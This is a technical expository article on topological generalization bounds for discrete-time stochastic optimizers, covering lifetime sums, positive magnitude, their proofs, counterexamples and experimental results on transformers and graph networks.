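# Tolga Birdal and co-authors on topological generalization bounds for discrete-time stochastic optimizers

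## Why did earlier bounds based on fractal dimension not apply to real training runs?

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a machine-learning model may do on new data than on its training data. Several earlier papers linked generalization to the fractal dimension of a training run, but their theorems concerned infinite sets of parameter values, and a computer only produces finite ones. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis, Sarkar, Birdal and Şimşekli, NeurIPS 2024), which shares authors with most of that earlier work, proves two bounds for training runs with a finite number of steps. These bounds are topological, meaning they depend on the shape of the set of parameter values the model passes through during training.

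### Generalization error and the trajectory

A neural network computes its predictions from a list of $d$ numbers, its weights, which together form one vector $w$. For an example $z$ (an input with its correct label), a loss function $\ell(w,z)$ scores how bad the prediction is. The training set $S$ holds $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. An optimizer such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights step by step, using a small random batch of examples each time, to lower the training loss

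$$\hat R_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i).$$

A user of the model cares about the expected loss $R(w)$, the average of $\ell(w,z)$ over new examples from the same distribution. The generalization error is the difference between the two:

$$G_S(w)=R(w)-\hat R_S(w).$$

Since the distribution is unknown, practitioners estimate $R(w)$ on test examples held back from training. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford in March 2024, Birdal (2024) asked whether one can assess and guarantee generalization before any empirical testing and without test data. Andreeva and colleagues give a related motivation in their broader-impact note, where they say they consider certified generalization key to safe and trusted AI systems.

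Classical theory bounds the error for every possible weight vector at once. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, say such a bound is typically about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of training examples. The smallest vision transformer in the 2024 experiments has 2,697,610 weights, and its dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images. That makes $\sqrt{d/n}$ about 7.3, but the difference between two error rates can never exceed 1. Better constants would not help much. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, explain that a guarantee for all weight vectors has to cover even those that merely memorize noise.

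An optimizer visits only a tiny part of this space. The trajectory is the set

$$\mathcal W_{t_0\to T}=\{w_i : t_0\le i\le T\},$$

where $t_0$ is an iteration at which the run is already near a local minimum of the training loss and $T$ is the last iteration. It is a set, so the order of the visits plays no part. Both $t_0$ and $T$ may depend on the data, for instance through a stopping rule. The worst-case error is the largest $G_S(w)$ over the trajectory, and a bound on it holds for every vector in the run, including the final one. There is a price: the trajectory itself depends on $S$, so arguments designed for a fixed set no longer work, and the bound needs an extra term for that dependence.

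### Three distances between weight vectors

To speak of the shape of a trajectory one needs a distance between weight vectors. Andreeva and colleagues work with three:

- The Euclidean distance $\|w-w'\|_2$ compares the weights themselves and ignores the data.
- The average absolute difference of training losses, $\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_i|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|$, compares how the two networks do on each training example.
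- The 0-1 distance is the same average with the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. It equals the share of training examples that one network gets right and the other gets wrong.

The two loss-based distances are pseudometrics, meaning they can be zero between different weight vectors. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections changes the weight vector but none of the predictions.

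A distance is useful here only if nearby weights have similar losses. Write $\mathbf L_S(w)$ for the list of the $n$ training losses at $w$. The paper's Lipschitz condition for a distance $\rho$ is that, for some $q\ge 1$ and some constant $L$,

$$\|\mathbf L_S(w)-\mathbf L_S(w')\|_q\le L\,n^{1/q}\rho(w,w')\quad\text{for all } w,w'.$$

For $q=1$, this means the training losses differ on average by at most $L$ times the distance. The distance $\rho_S$ meets the condition automatically, with $L=1$, and so does the 0-1 distance when the error is measured as an error rate. The Euclidean distance meets it only if the loss on each example changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights move. This is a strong requirement for a deep network. Dupuis and colleagues cite work showing that $L$ typically grows exponentially with depth in fully connected networks.

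The other main assumption is that the loss always lies between 0 and some constant $B$. The 0-1 loss satisfies this with $B=1$, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has no upper limit.

### The covering bound

The covering number $N^\rho_\delta(\mathcal W)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\delta$, in the distance $\rho$, that together cover the set $\mathcal W$. Covering a thousand vectors may take one ball if they are tightly clustered, or a thousand balls if they are scattered.

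Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, developed a general theory for sets of weights that depend on the data. From it Andreeva and colleagues deduce a covering bound, Theorem B.9 in their appendix. Fix a radius $\delta>0$ and write $N$ for the number of balls of that radius needed to cover the trajectory. Under the two assumptions above, the following holds except with a probability of at most $\zeta$:

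$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\underbrace{2L\delta}_{\text{radius}}\;+\;\underbrace{2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}}_{\text{covering}}\;+\;\underbrace{3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}}_{\text{data dependence}}.$$

The radius term $2L\delta$ accounts for the error from treating all vectors in a ball as equal to its centre. The covering term grows with the number of balls. The data-dependence term contains $I_\infty$, the total mutual information, which measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data.

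The proof starts from the general result that the worst-case error is at most the data-dependence term plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory. To compute this complexity, one gives each training example a random sign, finds the vector in the trajectory whose losses line up best with the signs, and averages the result over all choices of sign. The covering argument replaces each vector with the centre of a ball that contains it. The Lipschitz condition ensures that this shifts the average loss by at most $L\delta$. Only $N^\rho_\delta$ centres remain, and Massart's lemma, a standard estimate for the maximum of finitely many random sums, limits their contribution to $B\sqrt{2\log N^\rho_\delta/n}$. Doubling these two bounds gives the radius and covering terms.

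This inequality applies to finite runs. A trajectory of 5,000 vectors, the length in the 2024 experiments, needs at most 5,000 balls to cover it. With $n=50{,}000$ and $B=1$, the covering term therefore stays below 0.037 at any radius. But a bound based only on the number of iterations is the same for every run of that length, so it cannot distinguish a learning rate that generalizes well from one that does not. To do that, a bound must depend on how the vectors are spread out.

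### Letting the radius shrink to zero

The earlier papers measured that spread with a fractal dimension. Halve the radius of the balls that cover a line segment and roughly twice as many are needed; for a filled square it is roughly four times as many. In general the covering number of a $D$-dimensional set grows like $\delta^{-D}$. The upper box dimension extracts the exponent:

$$\overline{\dim}_B(\mathcal W)=\limsup_{\delta\to0}\frac{\log N_\delta(\mathcal W)}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

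For small $\delta$, $\log N_\delta$ is then about $D\log(1/\delta)$. With a radius near $1/\sqrt n$, the covering term is of order $\sqrt{D\log n/n}$. This looks like the classical $\sqrt{d/n}$ with the fractal dimension $D$ in place of the number of weights $d$, and $D$ might be 2 when $d$ is in the millions.

The argument fails for a finite set. Once the radius is smaller than the smallest distance between distinct points, each point needs its own ball and the covering number stops growing. The numerator of the fraction is then constant while the denominator goes to infinity, so the dimension is 0. Every finite trajectory therefore has dimension 0, whether the run was good or bad. Joining successive weight vectors by straight lines does not help, since a path of finitely many segments has dimension 1 whatever its shape (unless the weights never move).

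### From Hausdorff dimension to magnitude

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, avoided the difficulty by replacing SGD with a continuous-time process. They assumed that a Feller process, a random process that can include occasional large jumps, approximates the run well. The path of such a process is an infinite set and can be a fractal. They bounded the worst-case error along the path using its Hausdorff dimension, which is similar to the box dimension but allows covering sets of unequal size.

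The bound required many assumptions. The loss had to be bounded and Lipschitz in the Euclidean distance, and the path had to satisfy a regularity condition (Ahlfors regularity) under which the two dimensions agree. A constant $M$ had to limit the dependence between path and data. The bound also held only for $n$ above a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The experiments were still encouraging. Across image networks of 4 to 19 layers, the estimated dimension rose with the generalization error, and the 4-layer network, which had the fewest weights, had the highest values of both.

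Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, removed the Feller process and the regularity condition. They used the persistent homology dimension (PH dimension), which starts from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects a finite set of points. Raise each edge length to a power $\alpha$ and add up the results. The PH dimension of a set is the smallest $\alpha$ (strictly, the infimum) for which this sum stays below a fixed limit for all finite subsets. Take $k+1$ evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1. The tree has $k$ edges of length $1/k$, so the sum is $k^{1-\alpha}$, which stays bounded as $k$ grows only if $\alpha\ge1$. The segment has PH dimension 1, as it should: for bounded sets the PH dimension always equals the box dimension. Their bound reads

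$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}|\hat R_S(w)-R(w)|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{PH}\mathcal W+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$, again for a bounded Lipschitz loss and large enough $n$.

This theorem assumes a continuous iteration index. A real run has finitely many iterates, so its dimension is 0, which leaves $\log^2(nL^2)/n$ in the first fraction for good and bad runs alike. The inequality still holds, but its geometric part is uninformative. The experiments produced dimensions well above zero because the algorithm never takes the limit. It draws subsets of increasing size from the recorded weights, computes the tree sum for each, and fits a line to the logarithms of sum and size. From the slope $m$ it reports $\alpha/(1-m)$, which is a growth rate over the available sample sizes. This number correlated with generalization, and Birdal and colleagues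 proposed using it to choose training settings without test data, but their theorem does not explain why it worked on a finite run.

The 2023 paper by Dupuis and colleagues dealt with a different weakness, the Lipschitz assumption. They replaced the Euclidean distance with $\rho_S$ and needed only a continuous, bounded loss, apart from technical conditions on the coverings. For a seven-layer network on California house prices, this also raised the rank correlation between dimension and generalization error from 0.40 to 0.77. However, their bound had a more complicated term for data dependence. They could simplify it by assuming "geometric stability", which means that removing one training example barely moves the centres of the covering balls, but the bound could then shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*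 later restored the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but assumed instead that the limit defining the dimension converges uniformly in $n$.

Dupuis and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the dimension of the finite recorded trajectory is "trivially 0", and they treated the recorded points as an approximation to a full, infinite trajectory. Under the 0-1 distance, even an infinite trajectory has dimension 0, because $n$ training examples allow at most $2^n$ different lists of right and wrong answers. They therefore computed the dimension from cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss.

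Andreeva, Limbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks*, used magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points in a set at a chosen scale. Its growth rate as the scale becomes finer defines the magnitude dimension, which they showed equals the PH dimension for compact sets in Euclidean space whenever the magnitude or box dimension exists. Their bound is the 2021 bound with the magnitude dimension in place of the PH dimension. It relies on the same assumptions, and the magnitude dimension of a finite run is also zero.

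### Waiting for a stationary distribution

One paper in this line did treat the optimizer as a sequence of separate steps. In *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021) objected that continuous-time approximations of SGD typically need unrealistically small steps. They instead bounded the generalization error of a weight vector drawn from the stationary distribution, which a further step of SGD leaves unchanged.

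Their simplest example has a single weight and two training examples, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. With a step size of 2/3 and one random example per step, SGD moves $w$ either to $w/3$ or to $w/3+2/3$. The stationary distribution sits on the Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Its dimension is about 0.63.

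The dimension of 0.63 in this example describes only the limiting distribution, which a real run never reaches. A run started at 0 has at most $2^T$ possible positions after $T$ steps, so the distribution of its last weight has dimension 0. The same is true of a large network with fixed starting weights, because the training set contains only finitely many batches. Andreeva and colleagues object more generally that the bound becomes relevant only as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The bound also covers a single draw from the distribution, whereas they want to bound the worst-case error over a whole trajectory.

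A stationary distribution is not guaranteed either. Camuto and colleagues assume that the updates are contractive on average, which means roughly that a typical step brings any two weight vectors closer together. They call this assumption mild, but it seems demanding for neural networks, since a gradient step pushes nearby points apart wherever the loss surface curves downward.

Andreeva and colleagues keep the radius in the covering bound positive instead of taking the limit as it goes to zero. They replace the covering number with the tree sums and a variant of magnitude, the quantities from which the earlier papers had estimated dimensions. Without the limit, they no longer need the continuous-time process, the Ahlfors and geometric stability conditions, the stationary distribution or the unknown threshold on $n$. They can also use the 0-1 distance, because a finite set of answer lists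 is no longer a problem. They still assume a bounded loss and a Lipschitz condition, along with a technical continuity condition in the appendix, which they consider very mild, on how the distribution of trajectories varies with the training set. The bound also still includes the total mutual information, which they know of no way to compute for networks of this size.

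## How do lifetime sums and positive magnitude bound the error of a finite run?

The covering bound applies to finite runs, but the covering number is hard to compute exactly for thousands of points. Andreeva and colleagues replace it with the tree sum or positive magnitude (a weighted count of points), both of which can be computed from pairwise distances. The tree sum gives an upper bound on the covering number, while the proof for positive magnitude doesn't use covering.

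### The lifetime sum

Let $\mathcal T$ be a minimum spanning tree of a finite set $X$ with a distance $\rho$. The $\alpha$-weighted lifetime sum is the tree sum behind the PH dimension:

$$E_\alpha^\rho(X)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal T}|e|^\alpha,$$

where $|e|$ is the length of the edge $e$. A greedy algorithm finds the tree: go through the pairs of points from closest to farthest, and add an edge whenever it joins two separate pieces. The same tree minimizes the sum for every $\alpha\ge0$.

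The word "lifetime" comes from persistent homology, which tracks how the shape of a set changes with scale. As a threshold $t$ grows from zero, we link any two points at distance $t$ or less. Every point starts as a separate component, and each merger of two components ends the lifetime of one. Degree-0 persistent homology lists the thresholds at which these mergers occur. A merger occurs at threshold $t$ exactly when the greedy algorithm adds an edge of length $t$, so the lifetimes are the edge lengths of the tree. For the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the lifetimes and the edge lengths are both 1 and 2, so $E_1=3$. Higher degrees of persistent homology track loops and cavities, but the paper uses only degree 0.

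### The lifetime-sum bound

Theorem 3.4 makes the same two assumptions as the covering bound, a bounded loss and the Lipschitz condition. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the following then holds except with a probability of at most $\zeta$:

$$\text{worst-case error}\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha^\rho)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},\qquad K_{n,\alpha}=2\left(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

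Here $E_\alpha^\rho$ is the lifetime sum of the trajectory, and the last term is the data-dependence term from the covering bound.

The proof has to show that a short tree implies a small covering number. Fix a radius $\delta$ and choose as many points of the trajectory as possible, say $P$, such that the balls of radius $\delta/2$ around them are disjoint. Balls of radius $\delta$ around the same points cover the whole trajectory, because any point farther than $\delta$ from all of them could have been added to the set. So the covering number $N_\delta$ is at most $P$.

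If there are at least two balls, we follow the tree from each ball's centre towards another centre and stop at the first point outside the starting ball. By the triangle inequality, each such path is longer than $\delta/2$. All edges of a path except the last lie inside its own ball, so two paths can share an edge only if it is the last edge of both and runs directly from one ball into the other. Each tree edge therefore belongs to at most two paths. For $\alpha\le1$, the edge lengths of each path, each raised to the power $\alpha$, add up to at least $(\delta/2)^\alpha$. Summing over all the paths gives $2E_\alpha\ge P(\delta/2)^\alpha$.

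This inequality can fail when there is only one ball, since a single point has no edges and a sum of zero. A slightly weaker form holds in every case:

$$E_\alpha^\rho\ge\frac{P-1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Andreeva and colleagues print their Lemma B.12 with $P$, but they use $P-1$ when they prove the theorem. Rearranging gives

$$N_\delta\le P\le 1+2\left(\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}E_\alpha^\rho.$$

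The last step is to set $\delta=B/(L\sqrt n)$. The factor in front of the sum becomes $K_{n,\alpha}$, and the radius term $2L\delta$ of the covering bound becomes $2B/\sqrt n$, which shrinks at the same rate in $n$ as the data-dependence term.

### Why alpha is at most 1

The proof needs $\alpha\le1$ only to compare the sum of a path's edge lengths, each raised to the power $\alpha$, with the path's total length raised to the same power. For such $\alpha$, $a^\alpha+b^\alpha\ge(a+b)^\alpha$, so cutting a path into pieces never lowers the sum, but for $\alpha>1$ it does. If a path of length 1 is cut into 100 equal edges, the sum is 10 for $\alpha=1/2$, 1 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.01 for $\alpha=2$. With $\alpha=2$, an optimizer that travelled a long way in tiny steps would have a sum near zero, although its trajectory would take many balls to cover.

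Within the allowed range, $\alpha$ determines how much short edges count. With the radius chosen above, the expression inside the logarithm equals

$$1+2\sum_{e\in\mathcal T}\left(\frac{2|e|}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ every edge counts as 1, and the bound depends on little more than the number of points. At $\alpha=1$ each edge counts in proportion to its length, which is the strongest discount for edges shorter than $\delta/2$. Andreeva and colleagues say the theorem and its proof suggest $\alpha=1$, and they use this value in their experiments. Leroux and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated run in the plane, where a few long edges make up most of the sum and tight clusters add little.

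### Magnitude and positive magnitude

Leinster (2010), in *The magnitude of metric spaces*, developed the theory of a quantity that ecologists had already used in 1994 as an "effective number of species". Fix a scale $s>0$. A weighting gives each point $b$ of $X$ a number $\beta(b)$ such that

$$\sum_{b\in X}e^{-s\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\quad\text{for every }a\in X.$$

The exponential measures how similar two points are. It is 1 at distance zero and close to 0 for points far apart. The magnitude $\mathrm{Mag}(sX)$ is the sum of the weights. For two points at distance $d$, each weight is $1/(1+e^{-sd})$ and the magnitude is $1+\tanh(sd/2)$. It is close to 1 when $sd$ is small, about 1.46 when $sd=1$, and close to 2 when $sd$ is large.

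Some finite sets have no weighting at certain scales. Leinster gives a five-point example whose magnitude is undefined at one scale and negative at others. The distances in the 2024 paper do not cause this problem. Meckes (2010), in *Positive definite metric spaces*, showed that the matrix of similarities is positive definite for all subsets of $L_p$ spaces with $p$ between 1 and 2, so a finite subset has exactly one weighting. This covers the Euclidean distance. It also covers $\rho_S$ and the 0-1 distance, because both are taxicab distances (sums of absolute differences) between lists of training losses, divided by $n$. Andreeva and colleagues first merge weight vectors at distance zero from each other into one point.

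Even a unique weighting can contain negative weights, typically at points with close neighbours on several sides. Positive magnitude leaves these out:

$$\mathrm{PMag}(sX)=\sum_{a\in X}\max(\beta(a),0).$$

At large enough scales, all weights are positive and the two magnitudes agree. Leinster proves that this happens once every distance, multiplied by $s$, exceeds $\log(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of points. For 5,000 points and $s=\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$, every pair of distinct points must be more than 0.038 apart to meet this condition. Under the 0-1 distance, two networks that each misclassify less than 1.9% of the training images are always closer than that, so this result does not rule out negative weights for well-trained networks.

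### The positive-magnitude bound

Theorem 3.5 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 3.4 and also requires the trajectory to have a positive magnitude at every scale, which the three distances guarantee. For any fixed $s>0$, except with a probability of at most $\zeta$,

$$\text{worst-case error}\le\frac{2}{s}\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal W_{t_0\to T})+\frac{sB^2}{n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

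Such a result was hard to derive from the existing theory of magnitude. Lower bounds on magnitude in terms of covering numbers exist, but Andreeva and colleagues found them impractical here. They instead directly bounded the Rademacher complexity, which is the starting point of the covering bound.

Choose a random sign $\epsilon_i$ for each training example and write $f(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\ell(w,z_i)$. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over all choices of sign, of the maximum of $f$ on the trajectory. Let $a$ be a weight vector that attains this maximum, and let $\beta$ be the weighting at scale $Ls$. Apply the weighting identity at $a$ and drop the negative weights. This can only increase the sum, so

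$$1\le\sum_b e^{-sL\rho(a,b)}\beta_+(b),$$

where $\beta_+(b)$ is the larger of $\beta(b)$ and 0. Next, compare distances. The difference $f(a)-f(b)$ is at most the average absolute difference between the two lists of losses, which the Lipschitz condition limits to $L\rho(a,b)$. Replacing $L\rho(a,b)$ with $f(a)-f(b)$ therefore makes each exponential larger or leaves it unchanged. After multiplying both sides by $e^{sf(a)}$, one gets

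$$e^{s\max f}\le\sum_b\beta_+(b)\,e^{sf(b)}.$$

The left side contains a maximum over the whole trajectory, which is hard to average. On the right, each term involves one fixed weight vector. Because the signs are independent, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of each $e^{sf(b)}$ to $e^{s^2B^2/(2n)}$. The average of the left side is then at most $\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal W_{t_0\to T})\,e^{s^2B^2/(2n)}$. Jensen's inequality, which here says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, yields

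$$\text{Rademacher complexity}\le\frac1s\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal W_{t_0\to T})+\frac{sB^2}{2n}.$$

Doubling this gives the first two terms of the theorem.

Positivity matters because the comparison of distances and Hoeffding's lemma both replace an exponential with something larger, and a negative weight would reverse the inequality. If all weights are positive, the same proof gives a bound in terms of ordinary magnitude. Otherwise it gives no such bound, and Andreeva and colleagues note that ordinary magnitude still lacks a theoretical justification at moderate scales.

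The scale $s$ has to balance two terms, since a larger $s$ reduces the factor $2/s$ but increases $sB^2/n$. Taking $s=\sqrt n$ gives both a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. The paper also tests $s=0.01$, chosen for empirical reasons. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) later used the same two scales for image-generating models.

### A five-point example

Two side remarks in the 2024 paper go beyond what it proves. The first is that, if $\alpha\le1$, the lifetime sum grows whenever points are added to a set. The second is that positive magnitude tends to 1 as the scale goes to 0. A small example, not from the paper but easy to check by hand, contradicts both.

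In the plane with the taxicab distance, the points $(0.5,0)$, $(-0.5,0)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$ are all at distance 1 from each other, so their minimum spanning tree has three edges of length 1 and $E_1=3$. Adding the centre $(0,0)$, which is at distance 0.5 from each of them, gives a tree with four edges of length 0.5 and lowers $E_1$ to 2. For $\alpha$ below about 0.415, adding the centre raises the sum instead, but the experiments use $\alpha=1$.

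Theorem 3.4 is unaffected, because its proof relies on disjoint balls and does not require a larger set to have a larger sum. When $\alpha=1$, adding points can at most halve the sum. A walk around the tree on the enlarged set uses each edge twice and visits all the original points, so the shortest tree on the original points is at most twice as long as the tree on the enlarged set. The sum appears inside a logarithm, so a factor of two makes little difference to the bound.

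With $q=e^{-s/2}$, the weighting equations for the magnitude of the five points give each outer point the weight $1/(1+q)$ and the centre the weight $(1-3q)/(1+q)$.

| Scale $s$ | Each outer weight | Centre weight | Magnitude | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.51 | 1.98 | 2.49 |
| limit as $s\to0$ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The centre's weight is negative at every scale below about 2.2. Leinster gives a similar four-point example in taxicab distance, where the middle point's weight becomes negative once the points are close enough together.

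Ordinary magnitude tends to 1 here. Leinster and Meckes (2021), in *Spaces of extremal magnitude*, call this the one-point property, since a set seen from far away should look like a single point. Roff and Yoshinaga (2023), in *The small-scale limit of magnitude and the one-point property*, proved that finite metric spaces generically have it, though there are exceptions. Positive magnitude lacks the property in this example because it replaces the negative weight that would cancel the excess with zero.

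The limit matters because the bound divides the logarithm of positive magnitude by $s$. For two points at distance $d$, with $L=1$, the term $\frac2s\log\mathrm{PMag}$ tends to $d$ as $s$ goes to 0. Andreeva and colleagues had this behaviour in mind when they suggested that the bound may not diverge at small scales, which might explain why $s=0.01$ worked in some experiments. For the five points, the term grows without limit and is already about 139 at $s=0.01$. Theorem 3.5 remains true, but a bound of 139 on an error rate is useless. The paper's list of limitations includes the need to understand positive magnitude better at small scales.

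### Comparison with counting the iterates

With $B=L=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$, $K_{n,\alpha}$ is about 894. Increasing the lifetime sum from 10 to 1,000 then raises the topological term (the one with the logarithm) from about 0.038 to 0.047.

Counting the 5,000 iterates, with a ball of near-zero radius around each, gives a covering term of 0.037 and doesn't require a tree. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues use this kind of count to calculate their own bound in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2024 paper. They do so to avoid estimating Lipschitz constants.

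The topological term is smaller than the counting bound only if the lifetime sum is below about 5.6. Under the 0-1 distance, this means that, on average over tree edges, at most 56 of the 50,000 training images are classified correctly by one of the two joined networks but not the other. Theorem 3.4 also has the term $2B/\sqrt n$, about 0.009, which the counting bound does not have. With that term included, the lifetime sum must be below about 0.15. For Theorem 3.5 at $s=\sqrt n$, the first two terms add up to less than 0.037 only if the positive magnitude is below about 38.

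The two theorems therefore often improve little on counting as guarantees, and they can be worse. Unlike the count, they can rank runs of equal length. Andreeva and colleagues say that their main goal is to demonstrate a correlation with the generalization error, not to quantify the error directly. The size of the topological term does not matter for that purpose, because with $n$, $B$ and $L$ fixed, the term ranks runs in the same order as the lifetime sum, even though raising the sum from 10 to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the bound.

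## Do these measures track generalization in transformers and graph networks?

Andreeva and colleagues trained networks on eight pairs of model and dataset, using 36 combinations of settings for each pair. The runs with larger lifetime sums or positive magnitudes mostly generalized worse. It is less clear how much of this correlation comes from the shape of the trajectory and how much from the settings.

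### Thirty-six runs per model

Three of the models, ViT, Swin and CaiT, are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They have between 2.7 and 8.1 million weights, and each classifies images from both CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds). The other two, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN, are graph neural networks. Their data are the handwritten digits of MNIST, with each image turned into a graph of superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels.

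Each experiment starts from weights that already reach about 100% training accuracy. The optimizer, usually Adam, then runs for 5,000 more iterations, which form the trajectory. The experiments use a grid of six learning rates, which control the length of a step, and six batch sizes, the number of examples used to compute a step. They therefore compare the effects of these settings only late in training.

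Measuring the worst-case error exactly would require a test at every iteration. Andreeva and colleagues instead measured test accuracy every 100 iterations and subtracted the lowest value from the final training accuracy. For example, a lowest test accuracy of 78% and a final training accuracy of 100% give a gap of 22 percentage points. This is a good estimate as long as training accuracy stays near its final value. If a large step briefly damages the network, both accuracies drop, but the reported gap includes the whole drop in test accuracy and so overstates the failure to generalize. Andreeva and colleagues say that their main conclusions also hold for the gap at the last iteration.

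Computing the measures requires the distance between every pair of the 5,000 weight vectors. For the Euclidean distance, just storing the trajectory of the smallest transformer would take about 54 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. For the transformers, Birdal and co-authors therefore used random projections, which map the vectors into a space with fewer dimensions and, with high probability, change the distances by at most 5%. The loss-based distance $\rho_S$ requires the loss of every training example at every iteration, so they mainly used a random 10% of the training set. For ViT on CIFAR-10, they checked that the lifetime sum and magnitude change little with the size of this sample.

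Once the distances are known, a persistent homology library computes the lifetime sum, and an iterative solver finds the point weights needed for magnitude and positive magnitude.

The reported gap always uses the 0-1 loss, but the distance $\rho_S$ uses the unbounded cross-entropy loss. This departs from the theory, because only the 0-1 distance satisfies the assumptions of the theorems. In practice the two distances performed similarly.

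### Kendall's coefficient, one setting at a time

Kendall's coefficient $\tau$ compares the ranking of runs by measure with their ranking by gap. A pair of runs agrees if the run with the larger measure also has the larger gap. The coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

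A single coefficient can hide a failure. Consider four invented runs:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 32 | 7% | 21 |
| low | 256 | 8% | 20 |
| high | 32 | 3% | 11 |
| high | 256 | 4% | 10 |

Four of the six pairs agree, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$. The two that disagree are the pairs that differ only in batch size. The granulated Kendall coefficient reveals this by varying one setting at a time. The coefficient is 1 for learning rate, because the measure correctly ranks both pairs that differ only in learning rate, and −1 for batch size, so the average is 0.

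In the full grid, each granulated coefficient covers 90 pairs of runs. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.95 means that about 88 pairs are in the right order, 0.67 means about 75, and −0.67 means about 15.

### Results with the loss-based distance

The table gives the learning-rate coefficient followed by the batch-size coefficient, all computed with $\rho_S$.

| Measure | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, CIFAR-100 | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
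|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sum | 0.95, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.97 |
| Positive magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ | 0.91, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.59, 0.46 | 0.73, 0.97 |
| Positive magnitude, $s=0.01$ | 0.86, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.24, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ | 0.68, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| PH dimension | 0.93, −0.67 | 0.69, −0.47 | −0.28, −0.26 | 0.15, 0.07 |

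On the two transformers, the PH dimension ranks learning rates about as well as the new measures do. The new measures improve on it only for batch size, where the PH dimension puts most pairs in the wrong order. On the graph networks, the PH dimension fails for both learning rate and batch size, while the lifetime sum has positive coefficients throughout.

Other transformers gave weaker results. For CaiT on CIFAR-100, the coefficients are 0.67 for learning rate and only 0.13 for batch size. A coefficient of 0.13 means that about 56% of the batch-size pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

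Ordinary magnitude at $s=\sqrt n$, which the theorem does not cover, does better than positive magnitude on both graph networks.

### Euclidean distance, scale and optimizer

With the Euclidean distance, most of the new measures have the batch-size problem again on transformers. On ViT, the coefficients are 0.95 and −0.31 for the lifetime sum, and 0.95 and −0.59 for magnitude at $s=\sqrt n$. On Swin, they are 0.71 and −0.57 for magnitude. The graph networks don't show this pattern. The coefficients for the lifetime sum are 0.75 and 0.74 on GraphSAGE, and 0.77 and 0.93 on GatedGCN.

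Andreeva and colleagues suggest that the random projections may be partly responsible. For the lifetime sum, they can explain only a small part of it unless the runs have very similar sums. If every distance changes by at most 5%, so does the length of the minimum spanning tree, and two runs can change order only if their sums are within about 10% of each other.

Some of the published averages also need correcting. In four rows of the main results table, the average does not match the two coefficients it is supposed to combine:

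| Row | Learning rate | Batch size | Recomputed average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, positive magnitude at 0.01, $\rho_S$ | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ViT, magnitude at $\sqrt n$, Euclidean | 0.95 | −0.59 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Swin, PH dimension, Euclidean | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Swin, lifetime sum, Euclidean | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

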